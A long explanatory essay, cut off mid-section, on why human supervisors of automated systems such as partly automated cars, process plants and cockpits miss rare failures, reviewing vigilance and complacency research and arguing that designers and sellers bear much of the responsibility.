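# Why people fail at watching over automated systems, and who should answer when they do

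## The job of watching a machine, and the argument against demanding it

In the study of automation, a supervisor is a person who watches an automated system and must step in if it fails. Airline pilots do this for much of a flight. Control-room operators in power stations also do it, as do safety drivers, whom companies employ to sit in test vehicles and correct the automation's errors. Ordinary motorists now do it too, usually without any training. Psychologists began to doubt in the 1940s that people could do this work well, and the doubt has since grown into an argument about responsibility. If a supervisor misses the one emergency in months of faultless running, much of the fault may lie with whoever designed, sold or staffed the system.

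### From operator to supervisor

A driver on a two-hour motorway trip switches on a feature that keeps the car in its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Until then she was constantly making small corrections, which made her look at the road. Now the car makes them, but she still has to look, because the feature may misread the lane markings at roadworks and steer towards the barrier. At 110 kilometres an hour the car covers about 30 metres every second. If the mistake becomes visible 100 metres short of the barrier, she has a little over three seconds to notice it, understand it and turn the wheel.

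Engineers call her new role supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, the record of a workshop for the US National Research Council, defined it as starting, monitoring and adjusting a process that otherwise runs under automatic control. They thought the role was about a decade old and admitted that designers were "neophytes" at providing for it, though government and industry were adopting the technology anyway. Sheridan, in *Automation*, divides the supervisor's work into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. The motorway driver plans when she picks the route and decides to use the feature. She programs it when she sets the speed, and she learns if she remembers next time that it works poorly at roadworks. For nearly all of the two hours, though, she only monitors. Diagnosis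 and intervention, the reason she is there, have to happen within the three seconds.

Automation therefore changes the human part of the work as well as reducing it. Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2017), in *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision*, describe people going from task performers to task supervisors. They use the term "out of the loop" for the resulting problems, in which the person loses track of what the machine is doing, relies on it too heavily, becomes less vigilant and performs worse. Vigilance here means staying ready for a long period to notice rare signals that come at unpredictable times.

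### Who has to watch the road

The usual scale for automation in cars runs from 0 to 5 and comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021); SAE is an engineers' standards body. For the question of who watches, the scale comes down to this:

| Level | What the system does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or intervenes for a moment | Drive and watch |
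| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drive and watch |
| 2 (partial automation) | Steers and controls speed | Watch at all times and correct the car |
| 3 (conditional automation) | Does all the driving while it is on | Take over when the system asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving within a limited area | Nothing, while the system is on |
| 5 | Does all the driving everywhere | Nothing |

*Levels of Automation*, from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes Levels 0, 1 and 2 with the same phrase, "You drive, you monitor." PAVE (2026), a public-education campaign, distributes a version of SAE's chart that requires drivers at these levels to "constantly supervise" the car even with their feet off the pedals. So the duty to watch is the same from Level 0 to Level 2, but the driver loses the activity that used to keep her watching. At Level 3 she may look elsewhere, and the problem becomes how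 quickly she can return to driving.

The scale does not determine who is to blame after a crash. An older SAE summary, *Automated driving*, calls the levels "descriptive rather than normative and technical rather than legal".

Most driving automation on sale is Level 2, according to George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*. A Level 2 system can fail silently, meaning it errs without warning. George and colleagues staged such failures for 24 drivers in a simulator at Delft. In every automated drive, the car followed a path that would hit a motorcyclist unless the driver steered away. Their participants had an easier task than a motorway driver, since each drive lasted under two minutes and the instructions warned of errors. George and colleagues were studying how much control and responsibility people felt, and their set-up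 cannot show how often a tired driver misses a failure she has no reason to expect. It does show that the supervisor has to find the error in the traffic scene itself, with no signal to start looking.

### The Fitts report and Bainbridge's ironies

The doubts go back to the radar watches of the Second World War, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why operators missed rare signals late in a watch. A few years later, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Henneman, Frick and colleagues, 1951) applied his results to the design of whole systems. In it, ten American psychologists advised the US Air Navigation Development Board on what people and machines should each do in future air traffic control. Most later writers call it the Fitts report, after its editor, Paul Fitts.

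The group considered four arrangements, ranging from full automation to human control with better displays. They thought that one of these, an automatic system with a human monitor who takes over in an emergency, would often work badly. People with little to do for long periods grow bored and inattentive, they wrote, and "sometimes fall asleep". An alarm would not be enough, because a controller cannot decide sensibly in an emergency unless he understands the traffic at that moment and just before it. He would therefore have to follow the traffic closely all the time, in a job they ranked among the worst for keeping people alert.

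Their remedy was to reverse the roles, so that machines monitored people and stopped them from breaking basic safety rules, such as the rule against assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Railways had long worked this way. Men moved the traffic, and automatic equipment guarded against collisions. According to a later text from HFES, the American professional society for human factors, this "once radical notion" has become a cornerstone of system design.

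Henneman and colleagues did not think that watching always fails. They conceded that men monitored electrical substations and that in special cases a person might even be a more dependable monitor than a machine. Morris Viteles, who chaired the sponsoring committee, wrote in the foreword that readers might dispute the claim that people are poor monitors and that experiments could settle it. But most researchers took from the report its list of eleven abilities in which either people or machines were superior. Fitts himself later called the list "trivial and somewhat misleading". De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defend the list and complain that the report never got credit for its early warnings about taking over from a failed machine and about skills that fade without use.

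Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) made those warnings famous. The paper is less than five pages long and deals mainly with process plants, with some examples from the cockpit. It was written four years after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear station. In a 2017 tribute, also titled *Ironies of Automation*, Barry Strauch recalls that when Bainbridge wrote, managers, designers and regulators were calling for human operators to be removed to eliminate human error.

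Bainbridge replied that designers cannot get rid of the operator in this way. A designer who distrusts operators automates whatever he can and leaves them the tasks he could not think how to automate. The operator must still watch the process and take over when necessary, and automation makes him worse at both. Manual skill decays without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may perform like an inexperienced one when he takes the controls, which is also when the process is likely to need unusual handling. He also lacks a current picture of the plant. Operators who ran a process by hand would sometimes arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but an operator who must take over at once has no time to do this.

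Her most quoted claim is that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She concluded that monitoring for unlikely abnormalities is "humanly impossible" and that an automatic alarm has to do it. But somebody must then notice when the alarm is broken, and nobody closely watches an alarm that has worked for years. Making the operator keep a log does not help much either, since people can copy down readings without taking them in.

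The half-hour figure is stronger than the evidence for it. Bainbridge took it from Mackworth, whose observers missed more signals as the session went on. Their performance fell most steeply in the first thirty minutes, but they still detected signals after that. "Impossible" is a fair description of hours of faultless watching, but it is too strong for watching in general.

Bainbridge's other points do not depend on the figure. A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. If the computer weighs more factors than he can, and faster, he cannot check its decisions as it makes them. A good controller may also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the trend is past correcting, so she wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously". She also mentioned a plant where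 managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process back to manual. She attributed this to the job having become both very boring and very responsible.

For failures that unfold within a few seconds and without warning, she held that the system needs a reliable automatic response, whatever the investment, rather than more effort from the operator. If engineers cannot supply one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she argued, they should not build the process. Thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reported that technology had become faster and more reliable but the same ironies remained.

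### The argument in five premises

Bainbridge and the Fitts group were writing about design and had little to say about blame. Their observations nevertheless supply most of an argument about it:

1. In a long uneventful watch, attention falls or drifts, even in trained and willing people.
2. The more reliable the machine, the likelier it is that the supervisor misses its rare failure.
3. When a failure comes, the time left is often shorter than the supervisor needs.
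4. Nobody can fairly blame a person for failing at what people in that position typically cannot do.
5. Those who design, sell or staff the system can know this and can arrange things otherwise.

The conclusion is that much of the responsibility for a missed emergency is theirs.

The first three premises are empirical, and experiments could refute any of them. Psychologists call the fall in attention the vigilance decrement, meaning that people detect fewer signals or react to them more slowly as a watch goes on. The premise about reliability concerns automation complacency, which means checking a machine less than its possible failures warrant because it has been reliable so far. Making a machine more reliable can still reduce accidents, even if its supervisors miss a larger share of its failures. If a machine fails a hundred times a year and its supervisors miss a tenth of the failures,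 there are ten accidents. If an improved machine fails ten times and they miss half, there are five. This is consistent with the argument, which is about how to judge the people who missed those five failures.

The premise about time compares takeover time with the time budget. Takeover time runs from the warning or visible failure to the person's first effective action. The time budget runs from the same moment until it is too late for anyone to avoid the harm. If takeover time is longer than the budget, even a fully attentive supervisor fails. This premise can therefore hold where the two about attention do not, as with a Level 3 driver, who is allowed to be reading when the system asks them to take over.

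The fourth premise is moral, so measurements of reaction times cannot establish it. It is related to the principle that "ought" implies "can". An opponent may grant all the psychological claims and still reply that when the driver switched the feature on, she accepted a duty to watch the system and intervene in time to prevent an accident.

The fifth premise is empirical as written. Its claim about knowledge looks secure, because the warnings have been in print since 1951. It is harder to say in general whether designers can arrange things otherwise, because that depends on what else they could build and at what price. Getting from this premise to the conclusion also requires an unstated moral assumption: people who can foresee a harm and prevent it at reasonable cost should answer for it when they do not. Without that assumption, the argument would excuse the driver and leave nobody responsible.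 "Those who design, sell or staff" are also more than one party. George and colleagues divide control and responsibility among governments, regulators, manufacturers and the driver.

The words "typically cannot" are the part of the argument most open to challenge. Supervisors do catch failures, perhaps most of them, and an opponent will say that people can do what most of them manage on most occasions. But the job requires them to catch every failure. Suppose a driver catches each failure with a probability of 95 per cent, independently of the others. Her chance of catching all of twenty failures is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent, so she will probably miss at least one even though she is good at the task. The maker of a hundred thousand such cars can predict roughly how many drivers will miss one, though not which drivers. The argument therefore requires only that people taking reasonable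 care miss failures at a steady rate, and that the demand to watch treats each miss as a personal lapse.

The argument also applies only under certain conditions. Bainbridge accepted that an operator can shut a plant down by hand if the process can wait several minutes while he works out what is happening, so a supervisor with a clear alarm and that much time has little ground for complaint. The conclusion also covers "much" of the responsibility, not all of it. The five premises do not excuse a driver who chooses not to watch, such as one who puts on a film in a Level 2 car.

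## How attention declines during a long uneventful watch

The argument's first premise, that attention declines during a long uneventful watch, rests mainly on laboratory experiments. Psychologists agree that this decline, called the vigilance decrement, appears in the experiments, but they disagree about its cause. Some critics think the experiments themselves produce much of the decline.

### Mackworth's clock

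Mackworth's wartime work began in 1943, when the Royal Air Force asked him why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. The operators flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching a screen for a small blip. They were extensively trained and obviously motivated, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection* (Warm, 1993), yet they missed more blips the longer they watched.

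Mackworth reproduced the task on the ground. He sat each observer in front of a plain white dial whose single pointer moved one step every second. At irregular intervals, some shorter than a minute and some as long as ten, the pointer jumped two steps at once, and the observer had to press a key when he saw it. The watch lasted two hours, and each half-hour contained twelve double jumps among about 1,800 movements. Observers caught about 84 per cent of the double jumps in the first half-hour, 74 per cent in the second, 73 in the third and 72 in the fourth.

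Later experiments found the same early drop, followed by a nearly level stretch, in many other tasks. Warm reports that the decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and that at least half of it happens in the first 15, so the premise applies even to fairly short watches. But the smooth curve describes groups, and Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that individual observers rarely follow it. A falling average may therefore include some people whose attention holds steady and others whose attention fluctuates.

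Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. A telephone call during the watch, a half-hour break, or telling observers how well they were doing could reduce or even abolish it. Urging them to be especially attentive had no effect, as *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the field's first 75 years, recounts. That result matters for questions of blame, because an instruction to stay alert is often the only help a supervisor gets. The same review describes work by Melrose and colleagues, who found a similar decline in jumping spiders over about twelve minutes, which makes weak character an unlikely explanation. (Dolphins, on the other hand, kept detecting a target tone for five days, probably because they can sleep with half the brain at a time.)

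### Seeing less, or reporting less

An observer who presses the key less often may no longer see the signals. He may also see them as well as before and have become more reluctant to report anything doubtful. Signal detection theory, which psychologists began to apply to vigilance in the early 1960s, separates the two by counting false alarms as well as detections. Let H be the proportion of signals the observer reports and F the proportion of non-signals he wrongly reports. Then:

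d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the mean of a normal curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the observer can tell signals from everything else. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the observer needs before reporting a signal.

| Watcher | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
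|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 5% | 2.93 | 0.18 |
| Later, reporting only what he is sure of | 70% | 1% | 2.85 | 0.90 |
| Later, unchanged but absent a fifth of the time | 72% | 4% | 2.33 | 0.58 |

In the second row, the watcher misses three times as many signals as at the start, but his sensitivity hardly changes. The z-score for hits falls from 1.28 to 0.52 and the z-score for false alarms falls from −1.64 to −2.33, so the difference between them stays at about 2.9. A watcher can therefore detect fewer signals without becoming less able to see them.

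The third row shows what happens if the watcher's eyes and judgement are as good as ever, but he spends a fifth of the time looking elsewhere or thinking about something else. He reports nothing during that time, so his rates of true and false reports both drop by a fifth. The standard formulas have no term for such lapses, a possibility Jerison and Pickett raised in 1963. The formulas therefore give a lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion, although neither has changed while he is attending.

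Psychologists have argued over these three causes ever since. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory found that observers grew stricter about what they reported as a signal but kept their sensitivity, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. Parasuraman proposed a reconciliation in 1979, concluding that sensitivity declined only when events came quickly and the observer had to compare each one with a standard held in memory, such as the usual loudness of a tone. In 1995 See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies and found some loss of sensitivity in the great majority of them, with a mean effect of 0.73 standard deviations.

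Thomson and colleagues suspected in 2016 that much of this loss came from the way d′ is calculated. People make almost no false alarms in an easy task, so a stricter criterion can lower only their hits, which lowers the computed d′. They asked people to pick out the names of four-legged creatures from a stream of words, and for one group they mixed in creatures without four legs. These lures produced enough false alarms to measure. Comparing only the responses to targets and lures, they found that observers had become stricter but no less sensitive. Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored large parts of the older literature, and *The vigilance decrement* agrees with the critics on that point. More recent work fits a curve relating detection to signal strength and estimates lapses separately. The first such study found evidence of all three causes. According to Hemmerich and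 colleagues, later studies found only the stricter criterion and the lapses to be robust.

Observers have a sensible reason to grow stricter about what they report as a signal. Craig reanalysed 30 published studies in 1978 and concluded that observers expect too many signals at first, then adjust their reports to match the true number. They are learning how the task works, but they detect fewer signals as a result.

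When a car on a motorway is steering towards a barrier, a small loss of sensitivity in the driver hardly matters, because the barrier is large and in plain view. A lapse of attention matters a great deal, and a stricter criterion may too, when the car begins to drift and the driver has to decide whether it is making an error or an ordinary correction.

### Overworked or bored

The older explanation of the decrement, underload, is that the task offers too little to do, so arousal falls and attention wanders. In 1997, Robertson and colleagues refined this, proposing that repetition makes responding automatic and leaves the observer "mindless", meaning that he has withdrawn effort from the task without noticing. Resource theorists argue instead that continuous watching is hard mental work that uses up a limited capacity faster than the observer can restore it.

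The two accounts make different predictions about how a watch should feel. Grier, Warm and colleagues tested these predictions in *The Vigilance Decrement Reflects Limitations in Effortful Attention, Not Mindlessness* (2003) by having 64 students play quality inspectors for 50 minutes. Three dots flashed up every three seconds, and one time in twenty an outer dot was slightly too far from the centre, which marked a damaged part. Half the students pressed a key for damaged parts. The other half pressed it for every part except the damaged ones, a version that Robertson's group had designed to make people respond mindlessly.

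Detections fell in both groups. Both rated the work as highly demanding, far more so than other students rated a short card-sorting task. They also finished more distressed and less engaged than the card-sorters. They worried more about their own performance at the end than at the beginning, which makes it unlikely that they had stopped thinking about the task. The version meant to induce mindlessness produced the smaller decline in detections, but many more false alarms (15.8 per cent against 3.0).

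This is good evidence that a dull watch can be hard work, but weaker evidence that a resource ran out. The students gave their ratings after the watch ended, and repeatedly returning a wandering mind to the task may also be exhausting. Nobody has identified the resource, either. Chong and Baldwin (2021), in *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, note that the brain's energy use stays remarkably constant whether a person is working on a task or resting, so "depletion" cannot simply mean running short of energy. They think the two theories may describe different kinds of fatigue, one from having too little to do and the other from sustained effort.

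Experiments that vary the difficulty of the task have not settled which theory is right. Hemmerich and colleagues cite some in which harder tasks made the decline worse, as resource theory predicts, and others in which more engaging or variable tasks improved performance, as underload theory predicts. One experiment found a marked decline under low and high mental load but none under moderate load, though this result does not always replicate.

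In the opportunity-cost model of Kurzban and colleagues, the mind keeps comparing the value of the present task with the value of whatever else it could be doing, mostly without the person being aware of it. An hour in which nothing happens makes watching seem a poor use of attention. In a related account, Thomson and colleagues proposed in 2015 that mental capacity stays constant but control over it weakens, so more of it goes to daydreams. Both accounts explain why a reward can improve performance in the middle of a watch, which would be surprising if mental capacity had run out. Hemmerich and colleagues add that the improvement lasts only briefly.

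Mind wandering increases as performance falls. Schwartzman, Zanesco and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the association between vigilance and mind wandering*, gave 310 students a ten-minute online task in which they pressed a key for every digit except 3, and interrupted them fifteen times to ask where their attention was. From the first third of the task to the last, accuracy fell by about 7 per cent. Ratings of mind wandering rose by 26 per cent, though only from about 1.4 to 1.8 on a scale where 1 meant "completely on-task". Students whose mind wandering increased more also tended to lose more accuracy (r = −0.48), but a correlation cannot show which change caused the other.

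Schwartzman and colleagues also found that students who reported more motivation and interest showed a smaller increase in mind wandering and had steadier response times. An opponent of the argument could say that drifting may therefore partly reflect how much people care, which we do hold them responsible for. However, the students rated their motivation after finishing, when they may have had some idea of how well they had done. People can also care about the outcome without finding the watch interesting, as when a driver who cares very much about staying alive still finds two hours of lane-keeping dull.

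Grier and colleagues argued that the choice of theory matters in practice. If mindlessness caused the failures, they wrote, managers could do little except automate the task fully or take "drastic punitive action" against the watchers. Designers have more options if the cause is effort and strain, because they can make signals clearer, give feedback and reduce the load. This contrast is too stark, since designers can also reduce boredom. But none of the theories gives much reason to think that the threat of blame would keep people attentive for hours.

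### What happens in partly automated cars

A driver supervising a car differs in many ways from a student watching dots. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, reviewed 20 papers on drivers who monitored automation with no other task to distract them. The papers covered SAE Levels 1 to 3, a wider range than the Level 2 systems most relevant to this report's argument. Eighteen used simulators and two used real roads. The studies had 10 to 184 participants, and the drives lasted from two minutes to an hour.

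Researchers most often staged an emergency and timed the response. In one simulator study with 168 drivers, a parked van pulled out in front of the car, and those who had been supervising reacted more slowly than those who had been driving. Another study, with 36 participants, found slower reactions at Level 2 automation than at Level 1. McWilliams and Ward treat differences like these as signs of a vigilance decrement, but supervisors with their hands off the wheel may be slower from the first minute, because they have to re-engage with the driving before they can act.

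The only direct test of the premise is whether drivers respond more slowly as an automated drive goes on, and the evidence for this is thinner. Nine of the fourteen papers with staged emergencies staged only one, so they could not show a trend within a single drive. Three small studies, with 22 to 25 drivers each, found that responses slowed as the drive went on. In an hour-long test on a real motorway, 22 drivers pressed a button whenever they felt a vibration. They responded more slowly with the automation on than when driving by hand, and more slowly still in the second half of the automated stretch.

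Attention also appeared to decline on several other measures during automated drives. In one study drivers' eyes were shut for more and more of the time, in two others their heart rates fell, and in a fourth they reported more mind wandering near the end than near the start. Some detection tasks gave less clear results. Drivers asked to look out for a certain billboard, or for red cars, did not become significantly slower, and results were inconsistent when they had to respond to one of two tones. McWilliams and Ward suggest that such tasks may keep drivers alert by giving them something to do. If so, researchers who use them will tend to underestimate the decline in an ordinary car. The suggestion is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis that attention declines harder to refute, because a finding of no decline can be attributed to the task. The 20 papers also do not agree on a mechanism.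 Eleven of them attribute the decline to passive fatigue, mind wandering or both, often based on the same kinds of data.

McWilliams and Ward also mention an analysis of one automated car on real roads that needed its driver only once every 150 to 250 miles. At about 68 miles an hour, that is once every two to four hours, whereas Mackworth's observers had 24 signals an hour. An experiment lasting an hour or less can't measure how well people watch for an event that rare.

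### Is perfect attention impossible?

Sharpe and Tyndall (2025) argue in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* that perfect vigilance, meaning complete and uninterrupted awareness of one's surroundings, is impossible for humans, and that neither training nor willpower can change this.

Attention seems to work in pulses, rising and falling several times a second. The brain networks that support it fluctuate, and they compete with another network that is active during rest and daydreaming and supports memory and creative thought. Lapses and very short episodes of sleep become more frequent as a task continues, even in well-rested people. People may also have to refresh a goal from time to time to keep it in mind, which briefly takes attention away from the display.

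Sharpe and Tyndall then consider apparent exceptions. US Army Rangers can stay vigilant beyond the usual limits after intensive training, and experienced Buddhist monks can sustain attention for long periods in meditation. The drug modafinil reduces the decrement. Sharpe and Tyndall answer that these people manage their attention better but do not escape its limits, and that even elite performers show measurable fluctuations when researchers look closely.

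The answer is fair if the claim is about perfect attention, but few supervisors need that. A dip lasting a tenth of a second is harmless to a driver who has three seconds to react. A lapse of two or three seconds at the wrong moment endangers her, and we cannot tell from the rhythm of neural oscillations how common such lapses are. The Rangers and the monks are stronger evidence than Sharpe and Tyndall allow, because they show that the frequency of lapses depends on the person and the preparation. An employer might reasonably expect more of a trained safety driver than a carmaker can expect of its customers.

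Their conclusion is still a good objection to demanding that people catch every failure, since nothing in the evidence suggests that anyone can promise never to have a badly timed lapse.

### The charge that laboratories create the decrement

Some researchers have long suspected that the decrement is largely a product of the way psychologists study it. In 1987 Robert Mackie complained that his colleagues applied laboratory findings to working watchkeepers without showing that the laboratory task resembled the job. In the classic experiment, a novice looks for a faint, brief and meaningless signal, always in the same place, and nothing happens if he misses it. Operators at work more often deal with signals that are plain and stay visible. They scan several sources, make complicated judgements and know the consequences of a miss.

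Experiments that come closer to such work often find less decline. In the 1960s Adams and colleagues had people monitor between 6 and 36 sources at once, any of which could produce a signal. Warm reports that detection declined only slightly or not at all over several hours. Fisk and Schneider found in 1981 that the decline disappeared when people had practised a detection task over several hundred trials until it became automatic, which suggests that experiments on beginners exaggerate the problem for experienced workers. Hemmerich and colleagues cite a study of mammogram readers whose ability to detect signs of cancer did not fall with time on the task. Casner and Schooler's airline pilots also showed no decline over time while monitoring a simulated flight.

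Hancock (2013), in *In Search of Vigilance*, went further and called the decrement "iatrogenic", a medical term for illness caused by treatment. In his view, the decline is how people respond to being forced to monitor a display they would never choose to look at, rather than a sign that their capacity for watching wears out. He suggested that vigilance may be one of several psychological phenomena that arise from modern technical environments.

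The defenders reply that the problem began outside the laboratory, with real aircrews and submarines. Hemmerich and colleagues accept that experiments should be more realistic, but they point to declines in realistic studies of automated driving and in surveillance and military monitoring. Their claim that driving studies "consistently" show a decline is stronger than the evidence in *Underload on the Road* justifies. Studies there find that responses slow over a drive, but some detection tasks showed no clear change.

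The objection shows that detection need not fall with time in every kind of watch. Skilled people with varied work, clear signals and something at stake can perform steadily for hours. But steady performance may still be poor. Adams's observers missed many signals from beginning to end, and a supervisor who catches four out of five failures in both the first minute and the third hour shows no decrement but still misses one in five. For the argument about responsibility, the chance of missing a failure when it comes matters more than whether that chance rises over time, so the premise would be safer if it said that attention is unreliable throughout an uneventful watch and often becomes more so.

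Hancock's version of the objection also helps the opponent less than it seems to. If compulsory monitoring causes the decline, then whoever designs a job around it helps to cause the decline, in a control room as much as in a laboratory. A Level 2 car on an empty motorway has most of the features he complains of: the driver has to watch, hardly anything happens, and she seldom learns whether she is watching well. Unlike the laboratory volunteer, she chose to switch the system on and can switch it off when she notices her attention slipping. But Kurzban's model, in which the weighing goes on mostly outside awareness, gives some reason to doubt that people notice in time.

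## Why a reliable machine's rare failure is missed

The argument's second premise is that supervisors miss a larger share of a machine's failures as those failures become rarer. If lapses of attention came at random, the share would be the same whether the machine failed every hour or once a year. It could rise because people overlook things they seldom see, check less when a machine has a good record, or let their minds wander when nothing needs their attention. Psychologists have mostly studied these causes in separate experiments, and the evidence is better for some than for others.

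### Targets that hardly ever appear

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search displays for a target and varied its prevalence, meaning the share of displays that contained one. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30 per cent when one display in a hundred did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

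The effect worries people who run screening programmes. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, radiologists in North America can expect three or four breast cancers per thousand women screened. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that even trained radiologists and airport screeners are prone to the effect.

A radiologist can look at an image for as long as she likes, but a car's mistake may be over in seconds. In a study closer to driving, Kosovicheva and colleagues showed drivers dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second and asked whether each contained a hazard that called for immediate evasive action. In most of their experiments, hazards appeared in half the clips in one session and in 4 per cent of the clips in the other. The drivers were about twice as likely to miss a hazard when hazards were rare. In one experiment,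 the researchers told half the drivers about this effect beforehand, but it made no difference.

People can miss even very dangerous road hazards more often when hazards are rare. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, combined the results above with ratings from 48 other drivers of how hazardous each clip looked. People missed fewer of the most hazardous clips overall. But when they learned after every clip whether they had been right, their miss rate even for the most hazardous quarter was at least twice as high at 4 per cent prevalence as at 50 per cent. The pattern was weaker in the experiments that gave less feedback. Participants watched the clips online and were in no danger, so real danger may sharpen attention more than these experiments could show.

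The usual explanation is that rarity makes people require more evidence before they report a target, rather than making them less able to see it. They may also stop each search sooner. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe how feedback tends to strengthen this habit, because a long run of correct "nothing there" answers teaches people how rare the targets are. Similarly, each time a motorist suspects that her car is drifting and it then corrects itself, she learns that she need not have worried.

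### How much evidence to demand

Becoming stricter can be the right response to rarity, and signal detection theory has an exact rule for it. Suppose a watcher notices something ambiguous, such as a slight movement towards the lane marking. Let p be the probability of a real signal before she looks. The likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable this evidence would be if the signal were real than if it were not. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of a real signal are now:

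odds = [p/(1 − p)] × likelihood ratio

She should report a signal if these odds, multiplied by the cost of missing a real one, are greater than the cost of a false alarm. (Each cost is the difference between getting that case wrong and getting it right.) Rearranging gives the smallest likelihood ratio on which she should act:

β = [(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the last term is 1. For a signal that is present half the time, β is then 1, and she should report the signal whenever the evidence favours it even slightly. If the signal is present only one time in a hundred, β rises to 99.

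The table shows what happens to a watcher who follows this rule perfectly and whose sensitivity, d′, is 3 in every row.

| Chance of a signal | Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm | β | Signals missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 | 7% | 7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 99 | 51% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 1 | 7% | 7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1% | 23% |

When signals are rare and a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the ideal watcher misses half the signals, even though she sees as well as ever and follows the best possible policy. Wolfe's volunteers also missed more signals when they were rare, but the increase was smaller. A miss rate that rises as signals become rarer therefore doesn't prove carelessness. But if a miss is a thousand times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy is to report a signal on slight evidence and accept many false alarms.

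This looks bad for the driver, because a missed steering error can kill and taking the wheel needlessly does almost no harm. But real failures are also much rarer than one in a hundred. Suppose a car needs its driver once every two hours, and she judges once a second whether it is going wrong. Then p is about 1 in 7,200, and a miss has to be about 7,200 times as bad as a false alarm to bring β back down to 1. A fatal crash surely is that much worse. But at the sensitivity in the table, a β of 1 would make her take the wheel needlessly about 240 times an hour. Real drivers gather evidence over more than a second, so the true number would be lower, but a driver who followed the rule would still take over so often that the feature would be pointless.

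People also adjust to the consequences of errors less than they should according to the formula. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards made people quicker and more accurate at finding rare targets, but prevalence still influenced them more than reward did. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the task, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to slow down. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only change that helped was mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also produced more false alarms.

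Strictness cannot explain every miss, because it matters mainly when the evidence is unclear. If d′ were 6, as it might be for a concrete barrier straight ahead, a watcher with a β of 99 would miss only about 1 per cent of signals. A supervisor who misses something that obvious was probably either not looking at it or not thinking about what she saw.

### Trust and competing tasks

One reason for not looking is trust. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, were the first to show its effect on performance in an experiment. Forty people worked at a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel themselves while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions. The routine missed some, and the participants had to catch those. The share it caught stayed constant for some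 participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed than those with the alternating one.

This is good evidence for automation complacency, but it supports the premise less clearly than later writers often imply. The difference was between steady and changing reliability, so the result does not show that people watch a reliable machine less carefully than an unreliable one. Complacency also disappeared when monitoring was people's only task, and they then detected failures very efficiently however reliable the automation was.

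A routine that fails repeatedly within half an hour is also a poor stand-in for one that fails once in months. Still, the experiment does suggest that trust does harm by letting operators shift their attention to other work. Later eye-movement studies are consistent with this. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) reports that operators look at the underlying information less often when they use automation than when they control the system by hand.

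People who had only to monitor the automation did well in laboratory studies, but this is limited reassurance because people outside a laboratory may not keep to that one task. A driver in a Level 2 car has no other work, but she can find some, such as reading the messages on her phone.

Complacency affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not overcome it, according to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. Airlines have had more reason than most employers to look for a remedy.

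### Monitoring in the airline cockpit

In December 1972 the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 were trying to find out why a landing-gear light had not come on; its bulb had burned out. While they worked on it, the aircraft descended slowly into the Florida Everglades without any of them noticing. Airlines responded by redefining the two pilots' jobs. The "pilot flying" would operate the controls, and the "pilot monitoring" would keep watch and call out as the aircraft climbed or descended to its assigned altitudes. Similar accidents continued. In 2013 an airliner crashed at San Francisco after slowing to an unsafe speed on its approach. None of the four pilots in the cockpit noticed the speed, although it was displayed in plain view.

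In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) asked whether something was wrong with the monitoring role itself. They tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, in a full-motion simulator at NASA. Each served as pilot monitoring on two arrivals and one approach, each lasting about 16 minutes, while a pilot working with the experimenters flew. Casner and Schooler counted the monitoring pilots' altitude callouts. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether the pilot was thinking about the flight or something else, and noted whether the pilot was busy with the radio, the other pilot or the aircraft's systems.

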